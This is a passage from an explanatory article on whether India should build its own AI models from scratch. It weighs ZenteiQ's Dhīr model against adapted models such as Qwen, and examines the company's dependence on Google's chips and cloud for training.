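Ganesan's main argument for building from scratch is that companies release open models to improve their own ecosystems and eventually "may no longer want to share them", as he told Shaastra. He accepts that people can build applications on today's open models. If companies stopped releasing them, people in India could keep using weights they had already downloaded under a licence like Apache 2.0, but they would lose access to newer models. Training from scratch protects against that loss only if Indian companies keep training new models after Dhīr becomes outdated.

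Foreign suppliers can cut off hosted models much faster. Shaastra reports that in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, which led to calls in India for independent AI. The episode is a strong argument for models that run on Indian hardware, but it does not show that India has to train its own from scratch, since a downloaded Qwen model would also have kept working.

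Control of the training data is a better argument for building from scratch. Ganesh Ramakrishnan, who leads the government-funded BharatGen project, says in Shaastra that India "can and must control" the data, architecture and training process. A developer who adapts an existing model inherits whatever was in its original training text, including gaps and biases. These matter more for a question about local government rules in Marathi than for engineering, because the physics is the same everywhere. Shaastra notes that engineering models may not always need specifically Indian data.

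ZenteiQ's control over its data also does little for customers until they can see how the company used it. Outsiders can currently inspect the published training datasets of MiniCPM5-2B, a Chinese model, but not Dhīr's. A defence office that preferred Dhīr to a Chinese model because it worried about hidden behaviour would therefore have to trust ZenteiQ or get private access to its records.

Clear licensing is a weaker reason to build from scratch, at least when the alternative is Qwen. The base model that eulogik used, Alibaba's Qwen, has the same Apache 2.0 licence as Dhīr. Other open models have more restrictive terms, which a developer who starts from scratch doesn't have to check. Copyright claims over the training text are possible either way.

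One argument for building Dhīr from scratch is that the team gains skills, and this holds even if Dhīr is no better than an adapted model. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, argues in Republic World's *India Must Develop Sovereign AI to Avoid 'Digital Colony' Risk* that India must understand AI "at a fundamental level". A team that pre-trains a model has to choose the data mix, keep hundreds of chips working together and find out why a run has failed. Adapting someone else's model teaches much less of this. Small models are a cheap way to practise. Other Indian teams will benefit more if ZenteiQ publishes what it learned, including what went wrong.

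Manabendra Saharia, who builds models of India's geography at IIT Delhi, told Shaastra that the country faces "a false choice" between competing at the frontier and only adapting foreign models. His own work falls between the two. He and the American chip company Nvidia developed a prototype with 300 million parameters, trained on data from the Indian space agency.

### How independent a model trained on Google's chips can be

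ZenteiQ relies on Google's chips and cloud, and it also uses Google's software for its larger models. If Google raised its prices or the US government restricted access, ZenteiQ could have trouble training its next model.

The two released models are much less exposed, because people can copy the weights and run them on GPUs or phones without Google's permission. Those chips also come mostly from foreign companies, but a supplier cannot easily disable chips a customer already owns. Dhīr therefore gives India some independence in using AI, but much less in building it.

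Few countries could do much better. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that American and Chinese companies supply most components of AI systems worldwide, and Brookings (2026) concludes that no country can separate itself entirely from AI's global foundations. The policy researcher Maya Sherman says in Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026) that countries manage their dependencies instead.

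A more realistic standard is whether India could replace a supplier that withdrew. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion Data Sovereignty India AI Impact Summit* quotes a speaker, Sunil Gupta, who came close to this standard when he said that India should not let "a single country or a single company" define its digital future. By that standard, ZenteiQ's reliance on Google is a bigger problem than its use of foreign chips in itself. Several cloud companies in India rent out Nvidia GPUs, but customers mostly rent TPUs from Google.

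Google's training software also runs on GPUs, so ZenteiQ could probably switch to them, although it would have to adjust its code and might lose months. Training even a small Dhīr model on another provider's GPUs would show how hard the switch is, and would cost far less than finding out halfway through the 35B run.
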